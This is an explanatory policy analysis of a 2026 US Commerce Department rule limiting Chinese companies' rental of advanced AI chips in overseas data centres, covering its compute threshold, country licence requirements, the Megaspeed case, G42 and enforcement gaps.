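The gap came from BIS's reading of its regulations. In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice mattered far more after October 2022, when BIS began refusing Chinese companies the chips themselves.

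BIS asked for comments on the gap in 2023 but left it open for three more years. By early 2026, a company in Shanghai that bought H200s under the China policy in the Federal Register (2026) had to screen its remote users, while a company in Singapore could rent much faster B300s to Chinese customers and had no comparable duty.

For about a year, some Chinese companies outside China could apparently buy chips as well. BIS had required a licence for such sales since 2023. But the Diffusion Rule replaced the older requirements with a worldwide one, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, sellers could argue that nothing had replaced it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces the loophole to that announcement and reports that it is unclear how many chips were bought this way.

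In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce the requirement for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. NTD notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. A Chinese company in Malaysia could therefore keep its existing cluster and rent more computing power from another company nearby.

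### How much Chinese companies were renting

The public evidence is indirect. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) instead describes a refusal to supply anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Either way, Nvidia would have had little reason to set the limit at half unless some customers were above it.

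After the rule came out, thousands of B300s went up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, Stan reports. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that sum may be due to the new licence requirement in five countries and unrelated to Chinese tenants, so it is a poor measure of rentals alone.

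*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from the same firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips were smuggled into China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Rentals were probably worth billions of dollars, but nobody outside the industry can say how many chips they involved.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Before BIS acted, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would bring remote access under export-control law, so BIS could regulate a rental even if no chip moved or changed hands.

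The Senate has not passed the Act. On 17 November, Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, mentioned a bill pending in the Senate, presumably this one, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as forthcoming legislation. The House included three other export-control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill that month.

The Act would still be useful now that BIS has a rule, because a later administration can repeal the rule without Congress. A company challenging the rule in court can also cite BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014 against it, and a statute would end that argument.

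### Megaspeed and the timing

BIS released the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling case. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026) cites reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

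Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before the rule, Stan reports. He was back in charge by 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues. His resignation is not in itself evidence that Nvidia knew of any diversion, but it drew intense attention to where the company's chips were going.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. The House had voted on the issue ten months earlier, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published before the rule's release, already called it long-awaited and said it could help the department answer its critics.

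The new licence requirement for Singapore is the part of the rule closest to the Megaspeed case. Most companies based there could previously import advanced chips without a licence, so BIS received no applications that would let it examine their owners and customers before the chips arrived.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects exporters and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

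The threshold is low:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Approximate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 28 eight-chip servers, or three 72-chip racks |

At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, 222 B300s need only about half a megawatt. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-group country import more than twice the computing power of those chips every year without a licence.

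A Chinese developer could not train a leading model within this limit. At their theoretical 8-bit speed, 759 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. They would need more than two years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights, and more than six years at a third of that speed. But the chips would be enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users.

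TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 B300s for a day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 200 for a year does not, even though it gets 73 times as much computing.

Descriptions of the rule also differ on whose use counts towards the limit. BIS refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 B200s from one data centre, each uses 3.6 million TPP, well within the limit, but together they use 36 million. An operator would be wise to count them together until BIS says otherwise.

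### Linked sites and later changes of use

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four linked sites that each supply 4 million TPP to Chinese companies count as 16 million. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

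A customer can still rent small blocks of compute from several unrelated operators. This would help little with training, but inference is easy to split across operators. This may be why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, expects Chinese developers to train models in China and run them overseas.

The rule also covers chips that were originally bought for a legitimate purpose. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 B300s for a European customer, loses the contract and offers a company in Shenzhen remote access to 500 of them. The operator now needs a licence before it can provide that access. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter.

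BIS could do this without fully abandoning its 2009 advice. The EAR already treats a change in a controlled item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS can require a licence for a transfer. BIS is therefore controlling how the chips are used, while computing capacity itself remains outside the regulations. Wiley concludes in its bulletin that BIS has greatly narrowed its old position but has not overturned it.

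Companies also cannot avoid the controls by building American chips into foreign equipment. The EAR ordinarily does not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. That exception does not apply here, so a server assembled in Thailand is covered because of its chips, no matter how much of the rest is local.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

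Under the rule, BIS will review applications above the threshold case by case, whereas it generally presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for a site outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 B300s in Malaysia than of owning them there. This difference is defensible because the United States can make a provider end a rental contract but would struggle to recover chips from a Chinese owner.

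BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. It reasoned that online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same national-security threat when they use chips this way. The exemption spares a large ordinary business, but someone has to verify how the chips are used. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so a data-centre operator would have to know which one its tenant was running.

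Apart from that exemption, both training and inference count towards the limit. BIS said it included inference because running advanced models could also support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had called overreaching, would have let Chinese companies keep renting chips for inference, so the administration's own rule is stricter on this point.

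### The February deadline

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS wrote that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply to existing data-centre services, not to pending chip sales, as Johnson has it. Shipments already on their way had only about a month to arrive, provided they met certain conditions.

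The threat of future restrictions is weaker than the penalties for an ordinary export violation. The reason may be legal, since it is hard to identify a new export or transfer for BIS to license if the chips arrived years ago and the tenant has not changed. BIS can still refuse the operator's next chip order, which would worry a growing cloud company, but an operator that already had all the chips it wanted might take the risk.

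Morrison Foerster also objects to what it calls "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator accused over a 2024 contract could reply that BIS had twice said publicly that such services were outside its regulations. That seems a strong defence, unless BIS can show that the operator broke some other restriction, such as the one on military use.

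As written, the deadline may also apply to clusters that Chinese companies own abroad. The May guidance let those companies keep using chips they had already imported. But a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that works for its parent in Beijing is providing computing power to a company headquartered in China, so it would seem to need a licence by February if it exceeds 12 million TPP.

### Five more countries

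The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the tenants will be. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian or German competitor there has to apply. This will probably move business towards American cloud companies, which are easier for BIS to supervise. Local firms will see the exemption as protectionism, and they have a point, since an honest Singaporean company faces the same restrictions as a dishonest one.

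The exemption covers only the licence for the destination. Microsoft would still need a licence under the data-centre control to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia.

BIS also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse position in the Country Groups. It could also blacklist the companies and people involved. The threat gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to police their own data centres, which they can do far more easily than BIS, a small agency in Washington. But BIS did not say what counts as tolerating evasion, so a government cannot know how much enforcement would be enough.

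### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights. BIS restored the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It kept the licence exception for developing, manufacturing and storing chips, and its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

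The repeal makes clear to exporters which rules apply. It also means a company no longer needs a special licence for the weights when it puts its best model on a server in Abu Dhabi, even though critics of the Gulf agreements saw theft of weights as one of the main risks. BIS never enforced the control, so little changes in practice, but restoring it would now take a new rule.

A third set of changes applies to companies that make and package advanced chips. They must presume that certain chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS gave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. The aim is to stop such designers from having their own AI chips made abroad without American oversight.

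### G42 and Chinese tenants in Abu Dhabi

The November rule also applies to the UAE buyers that were exempted from chip licensing in July, because their exemption does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which now contains the data-centre control. Nvidia can therefore normally ship chips to G42 without a licence, but needs one if it knows that G42 will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. If G42 takes on such customers later, G42 must apply for the licence.

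Under the limit, G42 could rent Chinese companies only 222, or about 0.6 per cent, of the 35,000 GB300s that the United States authorised in November 2025.

The rule largely resolves, in law, the concern that Chinese companies would have unrestricted use of chips in the UAE. The critics in Just Security raised it in July, when nothing had yet replaced the old licence conditions on Chinese customers. The rule also covers chips that arrived between July and November if G42 uses them for a prohibited service.

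The rule does less to address the critics' other complaint, that the United States would know too little about who was using the chips. Through a licence, BIS can require a buyer to report its customers and admit inspectors before it receives any chips. Under the new rule, BIS has to discover that G42 should have applied for a licence. The rule is also narrower than Microsoft's 2024 licence, which reportedly barred individuals in China and employees of Chinese organisations. It applies based on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so it would not cover an Emirati start-up with Chinese staff but no Chinese parent.

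G42 also has a new reason to become a US company by April 2027. If it moved its headquarters or found an American parent company, it might qualify for the American exemption in the five newly restricted countries and be able to build in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence. A Singaporean company has to apply to receive chips in Singapore that G42 can receive in Abu Dhabi without applying.

### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

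According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, ordered and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

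The Commerce Department did not explain why it wanted this known. It may have been distancing itself from a rule that fits poorly with its programme to sell more AI abroad. Or the White House may have taken over the drafting because senators were already asking why the department had been slow to act on Megaspeed. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that the department was not the rule's main supporter.

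BIS has to enforce a rule whose terms others chose, with the same limited staff that has struggled to catch smugglers. Its officials will decide the licence applications, interpret "linked data centers" and judge whether Malaysia is tolerating evasion. The rule's demands for ownership checks may reflect the Treasury's long experience of tracing hidden ownership through its sanctions work.

The government issued the 132-page rule, like the July rule for the UAE, without first publishing a proposal. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the rule. Industry is most likely to object to the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, since Morrison Foerster has already singled them out.

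### The response so far

The industry has gone further than the rule requires. Morales reported on 17 November that Nvidia had warned its customers about the risks of serving Chinese clients. Within ten days, according to CNBC sources cited by Stan, companies that sell Nvidia chips were telling cloud providers they would refuse to supply them if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies.

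A seller has good reason to ignore the 12 million TPP allowance. To use it, the seller would have to trust the cloud company to add up its Chinese customers' computing power correctly across linked sites for years, and a mistake would cost the seller more than losing a small order. As a result, Chinese companies with modest and harmless needs may find it hard to rent anything, even though BIS chose a threshold that would have let them.

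Suppliers also pulled back from South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four countries in the region for which licences are now required. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers they could not deliver existing orders, and banks put loans for related projects on hold.

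Data centres in Asia are courting American customers to fill some of the unwanted capacity, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7 per cent in a month, Stan reports. A fall of that size suggests that Chinese demand mattered to the market but was not essential to it. It also weakens the claim that the region's data centres cannot survive without Chinese tenants, though it is early to judge, since those tenants with existing contracts have until February.

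China has threatened countermeasures. The five newly restricted countries want the investment that Chinese demand was paying for, but they depend on American chips to attract any investment at all.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Rentals leave less evidence than smuggled servers, which have to pass through ports and customs records. A rental contract may leave a trace only in the operator's accounts and network logs, and location checks do not help detect rentals.

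The obvious way for a Chinese developer to evade the rule is to have a friendly company in Singapore rent the chips and pass on the access. BIS anticipated this by covering indirect access, and the ownership checks should expose a simple subsidiary, but they would not expose an independent company that resells computing time and lies about its customers. An operator could look for warning signs, such as heavy traffic to China or a small firm renting hundreds of chips, but it might be reluctant to investigate a paying customer.

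Large training runs are the easiest violations to find because they need thousands of chips in one place for weeks. Few tenants can afford that, so an operator that doesn't know who is behind such a contract has probably chosen not to find out. Small inference jobs spread over many sites are much harder to detect. BIS would do better to concentrate on large training runs, which also matter more for China's ability to develop leading models.

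Tighter rental rules may also make smuggling more attractive. A Chinese company that loses its rented cluster in February can apply for H200s under the January policy or buy Huawei chips, but neither will match the B300s it was using. Smuggled chips would match them, and the United States could not switch them off. If much of the demand shifts to smuggling, the rule could leave the United States with less control than it had over the rentals, unless BIS also gets better at catching smugglers.

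The largest remaining gap is in the United States itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad, since selling chips to a site in Texas is not an export. In January 2025 BIS said it would prohibit overseas inference rentals only if it also prohibited domestic ones, but it has now restricted only the overseas rentals. American investigators could examine a site in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese customer would get the same computing power. To close this gap, BIS would need authority over remote access itself, which the House bill would provide.
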